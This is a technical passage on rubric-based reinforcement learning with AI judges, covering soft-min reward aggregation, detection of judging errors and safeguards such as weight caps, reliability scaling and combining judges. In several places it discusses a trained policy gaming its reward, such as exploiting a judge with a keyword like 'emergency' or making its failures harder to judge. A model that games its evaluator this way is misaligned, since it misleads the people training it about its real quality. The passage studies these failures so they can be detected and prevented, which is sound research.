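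Combining the audit with repeat judging separates random errors from systematic ones. If the panel overturns a failure and the training judge passes the response on a second reading, the error was probably random. If the training judge fails it again, the error may be systematic, and the next step is to look for a feature that such responses share. If the panel members disagree, the criterion may be unclear. But Dixit and Hosseini's results showed that agreement does not prove the criterion is sound.

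Panel members also differ in strictness. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each member's marks with those of the other two. GPT-5.4 was the strictest. It failed what both others passed on 3.5% of all marks, and passed what both others failed on 1.0%. Gemini 3 Pro was the most lenient, with corresponding figures of 0.9% and 3.8%. Requiring unanimity to overturn a failure therefore gives the strictest member a veto and makes $F$ a cautious estimate.

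Using judges from different model families helps because they often make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. Independent errors would overlap less at these judges' error rates, so even a unanimous panel can be wrong. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with medical experts, the panel's unanimous verdict had a macro-F1 of 80.5, about the same as its members' individual scores. For medical criteria, physicians should therefore check part of the sample.

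### Raising the pressure on one channel

The checks above examine responses that the policy has already written. Another test, which takes more compute, briefly gives a channel extra influence over training and measures how the policy changes. It starts two runs from the same checkpoint, one with the extra influence and one without, and both the training judge and the panel score the results.

One could increase the pressure on a channel by adding a multiple of its Z-score to each advantage. This increases the credit for a pass as much as the penalty for a failure, whereas multiplying the Z-scores inside soft-min would mainly increase the penalty. Multiplying the channel's reward would have no effect, since normalisation cancels the factor. Montero and colleagues reduced the pressure on a channel by multiplying its Z-scores by 0.2, which lowered its weight share to 0.83 under soft-min and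 0.30 under hard-min.

The possible outcomes have different causes:

- If the policy has a genuine weakness that it can correct, the pass rate should rise under both the training judge and the panel.
- If the variation comes from random errors, neither pass rate should rise.
- If the policy learns to exploit the judge, only the training judge's pass rate should rise.

Most real channels mix these causes. Judging errors also make real improvements look smaller. At the error rates estimated earlier for gpt-4o-mini in medicine, a true gain of 10 points should appear as about 6. If scores rise by 10 points under the judge but only 2 under the panel, exploitation is a likely explanation.

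The result is most ambiguous when neither pass rate rises. The policy may already meet the criterion, in which case the panel's pass rate was high from the start. It may also be unable to meet it, or may never have produced a response that meets it, leaving nothing for training to reinforce. Putting the criterion into the policy's prompt helps separate these cases. If the panel then judges that the policy meets the criterion, the policy has the ability but does not use it unprompted. Mahmoud and colleagues found that with the whole rubric in its prompt, the untrained 7-billion-parameter policy earned a panel reward of 0.75 in medicine, about three times its reward without the rubric. Many of its failures were therefore omissions it could correct when the prompt specified what to include.

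The test needs about 1,600 independent marks per run to detect a difference of 5 percentage points near a pass rate of 50%, so it suits a type of criterion better than a single criterion in one rubric. At the speed Montero and colleagues report, 50 steps with a 14-billion-parameter policy would take about 80 minutes on eight H100 chips. Fifty steps may be too few to rule out exploitation, which can take hundreds of steps to appear.

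The pressure test is also an inference. The closest published evidence is from whole training runs, where Mahmoud and colleagues saw the training judge's reward rise after the panel's had stopped rising.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check on the whole run that needs no judge. The self-internalization gap measures how far the policy's normal behaviour is from its behaviour when it can see the rubric. They compute it at each checkpoint as follows:

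1. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses for each of 300 test prompts.
2. They compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each response with the rubric in the prompt, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$.
3. They take the rubric away and compute the average log-probability of the same response again, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$.
4. They average the difference over all the responses:

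$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative because the policy assigns these responses a lower probability without the rubric. For example, if the log-probability is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric.

Within each of four training runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence that the gap tracks the panel's reward. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward peaked at or near the end of training, while the gap and the panel's reward both peaked much earlier. In the medical runs with this judge, the gap and the panel's reward both peaked at step 250 for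 the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's reward at step 400.

The gap could also close because the policy's responses with the rubric got worse until they resembled its normal ones. To check this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade the responses written with the rubric. In the two runs with the weak judge, these responses' average reward stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer responses do not explain the results either, because responses grew more in the runs with the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing, than in those with the strong judge.

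A gap that stops closing can therefore show that a run has stalled, but not which channel is responsible, because the policy is given the whole rubric at once and the gap is averaged over every token. If the ambulance advice takes up 25 tokens of a 500-token response, averaging dilutes its effect twentyfold. Measuring the gap with one criterion at a time might help, but the dilution would be the same.

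A stall also does not show whether the cause is noise, exploitation or a policy that has learned all it can. If the rubric is bad, the gap may keep closing as the policy gets better at following it. All the published results come from training on a weighted mean, with one run per configuration, so it is uncertain how well the gap works with soft-min.

### Reading the results together

Repeat judging, rewording, response edits, panel comparisons and the self-internalization gap all have published precedents. Three parts are inferences from how soft-min works: the warning about nearly mastered criteria, the weighted audit of failures and the pressure test. The table combines them and is itself an inference. It describes typical patterns, and one channel can show several of them:

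| Check | Weak policy | Random error | Systematic error | Badly written criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate and weight share | Low or middling pass rate, often with a modest share | Isolated failures with very high shares on a nearly mastered criterion | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern |
| Second reading of failures | Most fail again | Most false fails disappear | Errors repeat | Verdicts may repeat or change |
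| Rewording | Little change | No more change than between plain repeats | Errors often remain | Verdicts change with the interpretation |
| Editing the response | Verdict follows the content | Verdict follows the content on average | Verdict follows a feature such as position or a keyword | People disagree about the correct verdict, or the correct verdict rewards the wrong thing |
| Reference panel | Upholds the failures | Overturns failures with no common feature | Overturns verdicts that share a feature | Members disagree, or agree on a mark that experts consider unhelpful |
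| Extra pressure | Both pass rates rise | Neither rises | Only the training judge's rises | Both may rise without better responses |

In an invented example, 125 groups of sixteen responses receive 2,000 marks on criteria about when to call an ambulance. The recorded pass rate is 92%, leaving 160 failures. In most of the failing responses, the channel for these criteria receives more than 90% of the soft-min weight, which matches the warning sign for random error.

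On a second reading, the judge passes 60 of the 160 failed responses and fails the other 100 again. Random false fails cannot explain so many repeats when the judge passes most responses. The panel marks the criterion as met in 57 of the 60 and in 60 of the 100, so 117 of the 160 failures (73%) are probably errors. The 57 errors that the judge reversed look random, but nearly all of the 60 that it repeated are on responses that give the advice in their last paragraph.

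Editing the responses confirms the pattern. Moving the advice from the first paragraph to the last in twenty responses changes 18 of the judge's verdicts to "unmet", and deleting the advice changes 19. The judge can detect missing advice, but it also tends to overlook advice at the end. The criterion's wording is probably not the cause, since rewording it makes no difference and the panel members agree.

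After 50 steps of extra pressure, the training judge's pass rate rises to 96%, but stays at 92% in the comparison run. The panel's pass rate is about 98% in both. The policy has learned to put the advice earlier, which is harmless. If it had replaced the advice with the word "emergency", the training judge's pass rate might have risen just as much, but the panel's would have fallen. Only 43 of the original 160 failures came from a weakness in the policy, so most of the weight soft-min put on failures in this channel went to judging errors.

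## Safeguards in the training objective

Training acts on a channel's failures even when most of them are known to be judging errors. The objective can limit the damage, but few of the possible safeguards have been tried with soft-min. Montero and colleagues tried a finite $k$ and weights applied after normalisation. Other researchers tested entropy weights, conformal weights and combinations of judges, but with weighted means or single overall grades. The other safeguards below are proposals that follow from the soft-min formula.

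Safeguards can be tested on the best response to the man with chest pain, which received a false fail on criterion 3 and so scores −3.87 on that channel and +1 on the other nine. At $k = 2$, the error lowers its advantage from +0.75 to −2.72, below the −0.95 of a response that gives only the ambulance advice. A good safeguard would put the best response back above the other one and still penalise a response that really omits the advice.

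### Limiting the weight on one channel

Keeping $k$ finite is the safeguard with the most evidence. Montero and colleagues report these HealthBench scores at the end of training, with the standard deviation over five seeds:

| Parameters | Soft-min | Hard-min | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.154 ± 0.020 | 0.136 ± 0.012 | 0.111 ± 0.036 |
| 7 billion | 0.152 ± 0.040 | 0.041 ± 0.070 | 0.022 ± 0.026 |
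| 14 billion | 0.217 ± 0.044 | 0.157 ± 0.077 | 0.042 ± 0.084 |

Soft-min scores higher than hard-min at every model size, but only the gap at 7 billion parameters is clearly larger than chance. These scores don't show why soft-min did better. The corruption test is more direct evidence about noise, because hard-min gave far more weight than soft-min did to a channel scored by coin toss.

The best value of $k$ is uncertain. In single runs with the 7-billion-parameter policy, constant values from 0.25 to 10 gave final scores between 0.010 and 0.129, with no clear trend as $k$ increased. The spread over seeds suggests that two runs with identical settings could easily differ by 0.06. The chosen schedule, which raises $k$ from 0.5 to 2, scored 0.204 in that comparison but averaged 0.152 over five seeds, a drop one would expect after picking the best of many noisy runs.

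A low $k$ also only partly limits the effect of a false fail. At $k = 0.5$, the false fail still takes 56% of the best response's weight and lowers its advantage by 1.30, compared with 0.39 under a plain mean. Errors make up more of the failures as the policy masters its criteria, so lowering $k$ late in training might be better, but Montero and colleagues tested only constant and rising schedules.

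A cap on each channel's weight would target the problem more precisely. Soft-min already chooses the least favourable weights $\lambda_j$ subject to a penalty for uneven ones, so the cap $c$ is one more constraint:

$$A_{\text{cap}} = \min_{0 \le \lambda_j \le c}\left\{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lambda_j Z_j + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lambda_j\ln(M\lambda_j)\right\}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{M}\lambda_j = 1$$

A change in one Z-score then moves the advantage by at most $c$ times as much. With $c = 0.3$ and $k = 2$, the best response has an advantage of −0.39 with the false fail and +0.78 without it, so it stays ahead of the ambulance-only response. A real omission lowers the advantage by the same 1.16, a third of the reduction under ordinary soft-min but three times the reduction under a plain mean.

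The cap needs no estimate of the judge's accuracy and almost no extra computation, but it does not protect against errors that occur together. If the judge misreads a response and wrongly fails it on three criteria, those three channels can still receive 90% of the weight.

### Weights after normalisation

Since normalisation cancels any weight on a yes-or-no reward, a designer who trusts one channel less than the others has to weight its Z-score instead:

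$$Z'_j = u_j Z_j$$

Here $u_j$ is the weight the designer chooses. When Montero and colleagues set it to 0.2 for their weak channel, without adding errors, the channel's weight share fell to 0.304 under hard-min but only to 0.826 under soft-min. If the reported share counts only soft-min's own weight, as its definition suggests, the effect of a change in the original Z-score is also multiplied by 0.2. The channel's total influence would then be about 0.17 of an equal share.

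Using the rubric's category weights in this way gave poor results with soft-min. The scores come from single runs with the 7-billion-parameter policy:

| Objective | Category weights | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | Before normalisation | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| GDPO | After normalisation | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Soft-min, $k$ from 0.5 to 2 | Before normalisation | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| Soft-min, $k$ from 0.5 to 2 | After normalisation | 0.192 | 0.078 |
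| Soft-min, $k$ from 1 to 2 | After normalisation | 0.201 | 0.000 |
| Soft-min, constant $k$ of 2 | After normalisation | 0.160 | 0.106 |

One possible reason is that a weight below 1 pulls good scores towards zero as well as bad ones. Suppose a response scores +1 on all ten channels, but one channel has a weight of 0.2. That channel's score becomes +0.2, the lowest of the ten, and at $k = 2$ soft-min puts 35% of its weight there. This lowers the response's advantage from 1.00 to 0.83, even though the response is no worse. A plain mean would also fall, but it would not put extra emphasis on that channel.

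Weights also change how strict soft-min is. Multiplying every Z-score by $u$ is the same as using a risk coefficient of $uk$ and multiplying the result by $u$. Anyone who adds weights therefore needs to choose $k$ again, and Montero and colleagues tried only three settings.

### Scaling scores by reliability

The same multiplication can express distrust of the judge. If the channel's reliability is $R_j$, the best linear prediction of the part of a Z-score that would repeat on a second marking is

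$$\tilde{Z}_j = R_j Z_j$$

Assuming the judge's errors are random, multiplying by $\sqrt{R_j}$ instead gives the Z-score that the response would get on average if every mark in the group were correct. Both versions are proposals for soft-min.

In the test case, let criterion 3 have a reliability of 0.25, which is plausible for a nearly mastered criterion, and let the other nine channels be perfectly reliable. The best response's advantage then depends on the treatment of the noisy channel:

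| Treatment | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | −2.72 |
| Reliability as an ordinary weight, outside the exponential | +0.50 | −2.07 |
| Z-score multiplied by $\sqrt{R}$ | +0.42 | −0.80 |
| Z-score multiplied by $R$ | +0.69 | +0.10 |
| Correct mark | +0.87 | +0.75 |

Multiplying by $R$ puts the best response well ahead of the ambulance-only one. A response that really omits the advice gets the same +0.10, so the omission lowers its score by 0.65 instead of 3.47. That is still more than the 0.39 reduction under an unscaled plain mean.

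The second row matters for methods designed for weighted means. It replaces the $1/M$ in soft-min with weights proportional to reliability:

$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_j e^{-kZ_j}\right), \qquad \pi_j = \frac{R_j}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} R_i}$$

At $k = 2$, a Z-score of −3.87 makes the exponential about 2,300, so cutting the exponential's weight to a quarter barely helps. To protect against a very low Z-score, a reliability weight has to multiply the Z-score inside the exponential.

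Scaling inside the exponential pulls good scores towards zero as well as bad ones. One could instead shrink an unreliable score towards the response's average on the other channels. But that assumes a response with good marks elsewhere probably deserves one here too, which brings back some of the compensation that soft-min is meant to prevent.

Measuring reliability also takes extra work, because the judge has to mark responses twice and the estimate goes out of date as the policy changes. Three published methods estimate trustworthiness in other ways.

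#### Entropy

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rate about 70,000 pairs of responses against ten safety rules. They then compared each rule's accuracy at picking the response that humans preferred with the entropy of its ratings, a measure of how evenly the ratings spread over the scale. The correlation was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other. Their method, ENCORE, therefore gives rule $j$ the weight

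$$w_j = \frac{e^{-H_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{-H_i/\tau}}$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy and $\tau$ is 2 by default. On the safety tasks of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, ENCORE scored 88.5% compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. The tests covered the reward model only, so they do not show that a policy trained on it would be better.

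Entropy is a poor guide to the reliability of yes-or-no marks. A criterion that half of the responses meet has maximum entropy even if the judge makes no errors, and one that nearly all responses meet has low entropy even if most of the fails are judge errors. With the error rates used earlier (5% false fails and 10% false passes), entropy weighting would give a criterion that 97% of responses meet 24% more weight than one that 50% meet, although signal makes up only 30% of the variance in the first and 72% in the second. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call entropy a "smooth proxy for informativeness" in *ENCORE*, the conference version, but their proof assumes that a high-entropy rule cannot separate good responses from bad.

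#### Conformal weights

Conformal prediction uses a sample of cases with known answers to judge how unusual a new case is. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, apply it to individual rubric marks:

1. The judge marks the response on the criterion six times, under six wordings of the instructions. The average mark is $\hat{v}$, and the majority decides the verdict.
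2. The judge does the same for about 2,000 criteria with known correct marks. The error score of each is $s_i = |\hat{v}_i - v_i^*|$, where $v_i^*$ is the correct mark.
3. The distance between $\hat{v}$ and the majority verdict $\tilde{v}$ is the new mark's own score, $s$. Its weight, before normalisation over the rubric, is the share of scores at least as large, counting the new mark itself:

$$\tilde{w} = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{N + 1}$$

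where $N$ is the number of known cases. The method guarantees that the chance of a verdict being correct and still getting a weight of $\alpha$ or less is at most $\alpha$. The guarantee requires the known cases to resemble the new ones, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the policy during training can strain it.

Training runs support these weights. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained with them for 150 steps of GRPO won 76.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, compared with 61.9% for a policy trained with equal weights. The win rate of a 9-billion-parameter GLM policy rose from 30.0% to 48.7%. These gains are surprisingly large, since the same weights raised accuracy on the preference benchmarks by only 1 to 13 percentage points. The runs used a weighted mean, so they do not show how the weights would behave in soft-min.

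Wrong verdicts can still get high weights and harm training, because the guarantee only protects correct verdicts from low weights. When the judge gives the same answer under all six wordings, $s$ is zero and the weight is always 1. If the judge misses advice in the last line under every wording, its wrong verdict would therefore get full weight.

The weights may also reward a policy for making its failures harder to judge. If a response passes nine criteria with full weight and fails the tenth, its weighted mean is 0.90 when every wording of the tenth criterion gives a fail, but 0.98 when the verdicts vary enough across wordings to cut that criterion's weight to 0.2. The method also needs six times as many marks, which in RVPO's medical training would mean about 46,000 to 157,000 per step.

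#### Prediction intervals

The reward model that Pan and colleagues train to predict a range of plausible rewards leads to a per-response version of reliability scaling. They convert the width of the range into a noise variance $\nu_i$ for response $i$ and estimate the signal variance $\omega^2$ by subtracting the average noise variance from the group's observed variance. For a response with reward $r_i$ in a group with mean reward $\mu$, the advantage becomes

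$$A_i = \frac{\omega\,(r_i - \mu)}{\omega^2 + \nu_i}$$

If every response has the same noise variance, this formula simplifies to the scaling above, $\sqrt{R}$ times the ordinary Z-score, where $R$ is the share of the group's variance that is signal. The formula also applies when some responses are harder to score than others.

The evidence comes from predicting fixed ratings. The model's predictions were more accurate than those of the competing methods on the half of the test data where it was most confident, and this held for all three datasets. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests in policy training to future work, so their claim that the method reduces reward hacking still needs support. Applying the method to a rubric would require a reward model that predicts a range for each criterion.

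### Reading a response twice

A second verdict from the same judge can reduce the effect of a lone false fail if the two Z-scores are averaged, rather than the marks before normalisation. If the judge fails the best response once and passes it once, its average mark on criterion 3 is 0.5, while the other fifteen responses have 1. Its Z-score is still −3.87, because normalisation rescales the smaller gap to the same size. Averaging the two Z-scores instead gives −1.94.

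Another option is to keep a failing mark only if the judge fails the response again. With a 5% false-fail rate and independent errors, the rate falls to 0.25%, and the chance of a false fail somewhere in a group of sixteen good responses falls from 56% to 4%. This adds little compute because the judge rereads only the responses it failed. However, bad responses also get a second chance to pass, so the false-pass rate rises from 10% to 19%.

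A third approach uses one verdict to choose the weights and the other to score the response:

$$A_{\text{split}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\big(Z^{(1)}\big)\, Z_j^{(2)}$$

Here $w_j(Z^{(1)})$ is the soft-min weight computed from the first set of marks, and $Z_j^{(2)}$ comes from the second. Double Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning method, separates selection from evaluation in a similar way. In the earlier example of ten channels with true scores of 0 and independent noise, the lowest score averages −1.54, but a second reading of the same channel averages 0.

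In the test case, a false fail in the first reading puts nearly all the weight on criterion 3, but the second reading scores it correctly at 0, so the advantage is about 0 instead of −2.72. If the false fail occurs in the second reading, the advantage is −1.20. The method removes the bias that arises when the same error affects both a criterion's weight and its score, but it doubles the amount of judging and does not correct errors that the judge repeats.

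Unlike soft-min, the method can also lower a response's combined score when the response improves on a channel where it is already strong. With two channels at $k = 2$ and both readings in agreement, scores of 0 and 0.5 give 0.13, but scores of 0 and 2 give only 0.04, because raising the second score shifts weight to the first. The method is a proposal and should be tested to see how often this happens.

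### Combining judges

Two judges from different model families can catch errors that one judge would repeat. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this in rubric training with a method called RaRE. Each judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 5. RaRE then takes these steps:

1. It reads the probability that each judge assigned to each of the five ratings and computes the mean $E$ and the variance $V$.
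2. It weights each judge by $1/(1+V)$. If one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between 2 and 4, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and the combined rating is 3.67.
3. If the judges' mean ratings differ by more than a threshold, it replaces the response's reward with the average of the undisputed responses to the same prompt. The response then has an advantage of zero.

They trained a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters for 100 steps and tested it on the English part of HealthBench. For medicine the threshold was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points:

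| Judges | How they combine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | Alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Alone | 0.338 |
| gpt-4o-mini | Alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and gpt-4o-mini | Confidence weights | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and gpt-4o-mini | Plain average, disputed responses dropped | 0.295 |
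| DeepSeek and gpt-4o-mini | Confidence weights, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

The plain average did worse than the better of its two judges, and on the winning pair neither mechanism alone beat a single judge. The full method also ranked first when GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from another family, graded the same responses. On difficult science questions it scored 0.412, against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference well within what chance could produce.

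The medical result needs to be replicated, because its confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs. With Gemini and DeepSeek, the score on a subset of the benchmark was 0.314 when no responses were dropped, 0.273 when 2% were dropped, and 0.330 when 5% were dropped. It is hard to see why dropping 2% would lower the score by 0.041, which is more than RaRE's lead of 0.025 over the best single judge.

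The cost is moderate. Judging one run cost $4.46, compared with $0.99 for gpt-4o-mini's share alone, and took about twice as long per batch.

#### A minimum over judges is not a minimum over criteria

Soft-min can also combine several scores for the same thing. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward for a response as uncertain and let an adversary choose its distribution, at a cost for departing from the expected one. The resulting reward is

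$$\tilde{r} = -\beta\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

This is soft-min with $k = 1/\beta$, averaged over possible values of one reward instead of over criteria. If the values are normally distributed, the result is exactly the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. The paper is theoretical and reports no training.

The two minimums protect against opposite problems. A minimum over criteria stops a response from making up for a failure elsewhere in the rubric. A minimum over judges stops a response from getting credit by fooling one judge, since a single failing verdict is enough to fail it. Suppose three judges each have a 5% false-fail rate and a 10% false-pass rate, with independent errors:

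| Rule for one criterion | False fails | False passes | Chance of a false fail among sixteen good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 10% | 56% |
| Fail if any judge fails it | 14% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Fail if two of three fail it | 0.7% | 2.8% | 11% |
| Fail only if all three fail it | 0.01% | 27% | 0.2% |

Combining both minimums would give soft-min many more false fails. A majority vote reduces both false passes and false fails, and suits most criteria better. Real judges make some of the same mistakes as each other, so the benefit would be smaller than in the table.

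Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from a single channel can backfire in the same way. Suppose a response scores 0 on ten channels, and the designer subtracts 1 from the least reliable one after normalisation. At $k = 2$, that channel's weight rises from 10% to 45%. The penalty was meant to reflect doubt about the judge, but soft-min handles it like any other low score and gives the noisy channel more weight. Subtracting the penalty before normalisation avoids this only if the penalty is the same for every response in the group. A penalty on the final advantage would lower the score of an uncertain response without shifting weight between its criteria.

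The penalty can also be too large. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ that controls how far the policy may drift from the original model, and recommend the variance formula when there are only a few scores. In RVPO's medical runs, $\beta$ was 0.04. If one of two judges passed a response and the other failed it, the formula would give −5.75, far below the lowest possible score of 0.

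### Baselines and strict minimums

The regret argument suggests reducing the pressure on a channel once the policy is close to the best average mark that the judge's errors allow. Because normalisation cancels a baseline subtracted from the raw marks, the correction has to act on the Z-scores. One possible form is

$$Z'_j = Z_j \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\max(0,\, a_j - m_j)}{\delta}\right)$$

where $a_j$ is the attainable average mark, $m_j$ the current average and $\delta$ the gap at which the channel regains full influence. In the earlier example with gaps of 0.03 for the ambulance criterion and 0.17 for the warning signs, $\delta = 0.1$ would multiply the first channel by 0.3 and leave the second unchanged.

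This would remove most of the damage from isolated false fails on mastered criteria. It would also remove the penalty for the rare response that really fails such a criterion, until these failures became common enough to reopen the gap. That may be acceptable for a criterion about plain language but not for one about emergency advice. The method also needs good estimates of $a_j$.

Reserving strict treatment for requirements that a program can check avoids the estimates. The objective could average the channels marked by the AI judge into a single score $\bar{Z}_{\text{judge}}$ and apply soft-min to that score and the $C$ channels checked by code:

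$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{e^{-k\bar{Z}_{\text{judge}}} + \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{-kZ_c}}{C+1}\right)$$

A false fail on one of ten judged criteria then lowers $\bar{Z}_{\text{judge}}$ by only 0.39. RVPO's tool-calling results support using soft-min on code-checked channels, but those experiments included no judged criteria.

The drawback is that a high score on one judged criterion can again make up for a low score on another. In the chest-pain rubric, a program could measure readability, but it could not reliably tell whether a response gives sound advice about calling an ambulance. A search for the word "emergency" would give consistent results but would be easy to fool. Strict minimums are therefore safest for format, length and similar requirements, which are seldom the ones that matter most to a patient.

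### Rebalancing without a minimum

Other designs shift training towards neglected criteria without looking for each response's lowest score. Their simplest versions react differently to noise:

| Design | Simple rule | One false fail on a criterion that all sixteen responses meet | A channel of coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal weighting | Weight each channel by $(1-m)^2$ | Weight of 0.004 | Weight of 0.25 |
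| Policy-aware weighting towards criteria the policy can learn | Weight each channel by $m(1-m)$ | Weight of 0.06 | Weight of 0.25, the highest possible |
| Alternating training | Train on one criterion at a time | Counts fully when its turn comes | Controls one step in ten |
| Rubric dropout | Apply soft-min to a random half of the rubric | Counts in half of the steps | Counts in half of the steps |

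In the first two rules, $m$ is the recorded pass rate, and the weights are relative to those of the other channels. The entries are calculated from these rules, not measured in training.

Focal weighting gives more weight to criteria with many failures, so it nearly ignores the isolated false fails that soft-min amplifies. But it also gives more weight to criteria with persistent false fails. If a judge wrongly fails 46% of responses on a criterion that all of them meet, that criterion gets about the same weight as one that the policy really fails half the time. More training cannot raise the pass rate, so the weight never falls. Favouring criteria with pass rates near 50% has the same weakness, because a judge that passes or fails responses at random also produces a pass rate near 50%.

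Alternating training uses one rubric criterion at a time, so a criterion with noisy scores gets no more than its scheduled share of training. However, scoring errors no longer average out across the rubric, and the policy may forget one criterion while it trains on another.

Dropout makes an error less frequent but no smaller. At $k = 2$, if the objective uses five of the ten criteria at random, the best response gets −3.07 when criterion 3 is included and +1 when it is not, for an average of −1.03. Real failures also count only half the time. The comparison is fair only if all the responses to a prompt are scored on the same five criteria.

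### Important criteria that are hard to judge

The main objection to reducing the weight of unreliable channels is that some of them are the most important. Format and spelling are easy to judge, but judging whether advice is safe often takes expertise. Weighting each channel in proportion to its reliability may therefore produce a policy that gives well-formatted but unsafe answers. In the chest-pain rubric, an essential criterion with a reliability of 0.3 would have the same influence as an optional one with perfectly reliable marks and a priority weight of 0.3.

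RaRE drops responses that judges score very differently. In one example, an essential criterion required the response to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The response argued that overriding it could be justified. gpt-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5 and a DeepSeek judge rated it 1.96, so RaRE would drop it. The policy would get no reward or penalty for violating the criterion.

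In four runs with this pair of judges, the method dropped about 25% of 25,600 responses because of such disputes, and gpt-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. Whenever the stricter judge was right, the filter removed evidence of a real failure from training. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could exclude cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that others miss.

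The usual objection to reducing the weight of an unreliable safety channel is that the channel needs a better judge instead. That is the right goal, but keeping the full weight on the channel does not protect safety either. If the judge's marks are mostly random, the policy learns little about safety and picks up noise. If the errors are systematic, the policy may learn to sound safe without being safe.

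A better judge is not always available, and a more expensive one is not necessarily better. Using GPT-4o as the only judge cost $18.42 per run, about 19 times as much as using gpt-4o-mini, yet the resulting policy scored 0.335, compared with 0.339 for the policy trained with gpt-4o-mini. The gap was larger with the independent grader, at 0.285 compared with 0.308. A replacement judge therefore needs to be tested and shown to work well on the criterion in question before it gets more influence.

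To limit the extra cost, a training team could have a stronger judge recheck only a sample of passes and the failing verdicts on essential criteria that carry the most soft-min weight. At the prices above, rechecking 5% of verdicts would roughly double the judging bill. For a few severe risks, such as advice to borrow a neighbour's heart pills, it may be worth failing a response if any judge objects. This would produce more false fails, but a false pass could do far more harm.

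Until a channel has a working judge, lowering its weight is reasonable only if something else covers its objective. The team should record the criterion's importance separately from its reliability, so that a low weight is treated as an unsolved problem rather than a low priority. Experts can test the policy on that criterion at regular checkpoints, and the team can stop the run if the results get worse.
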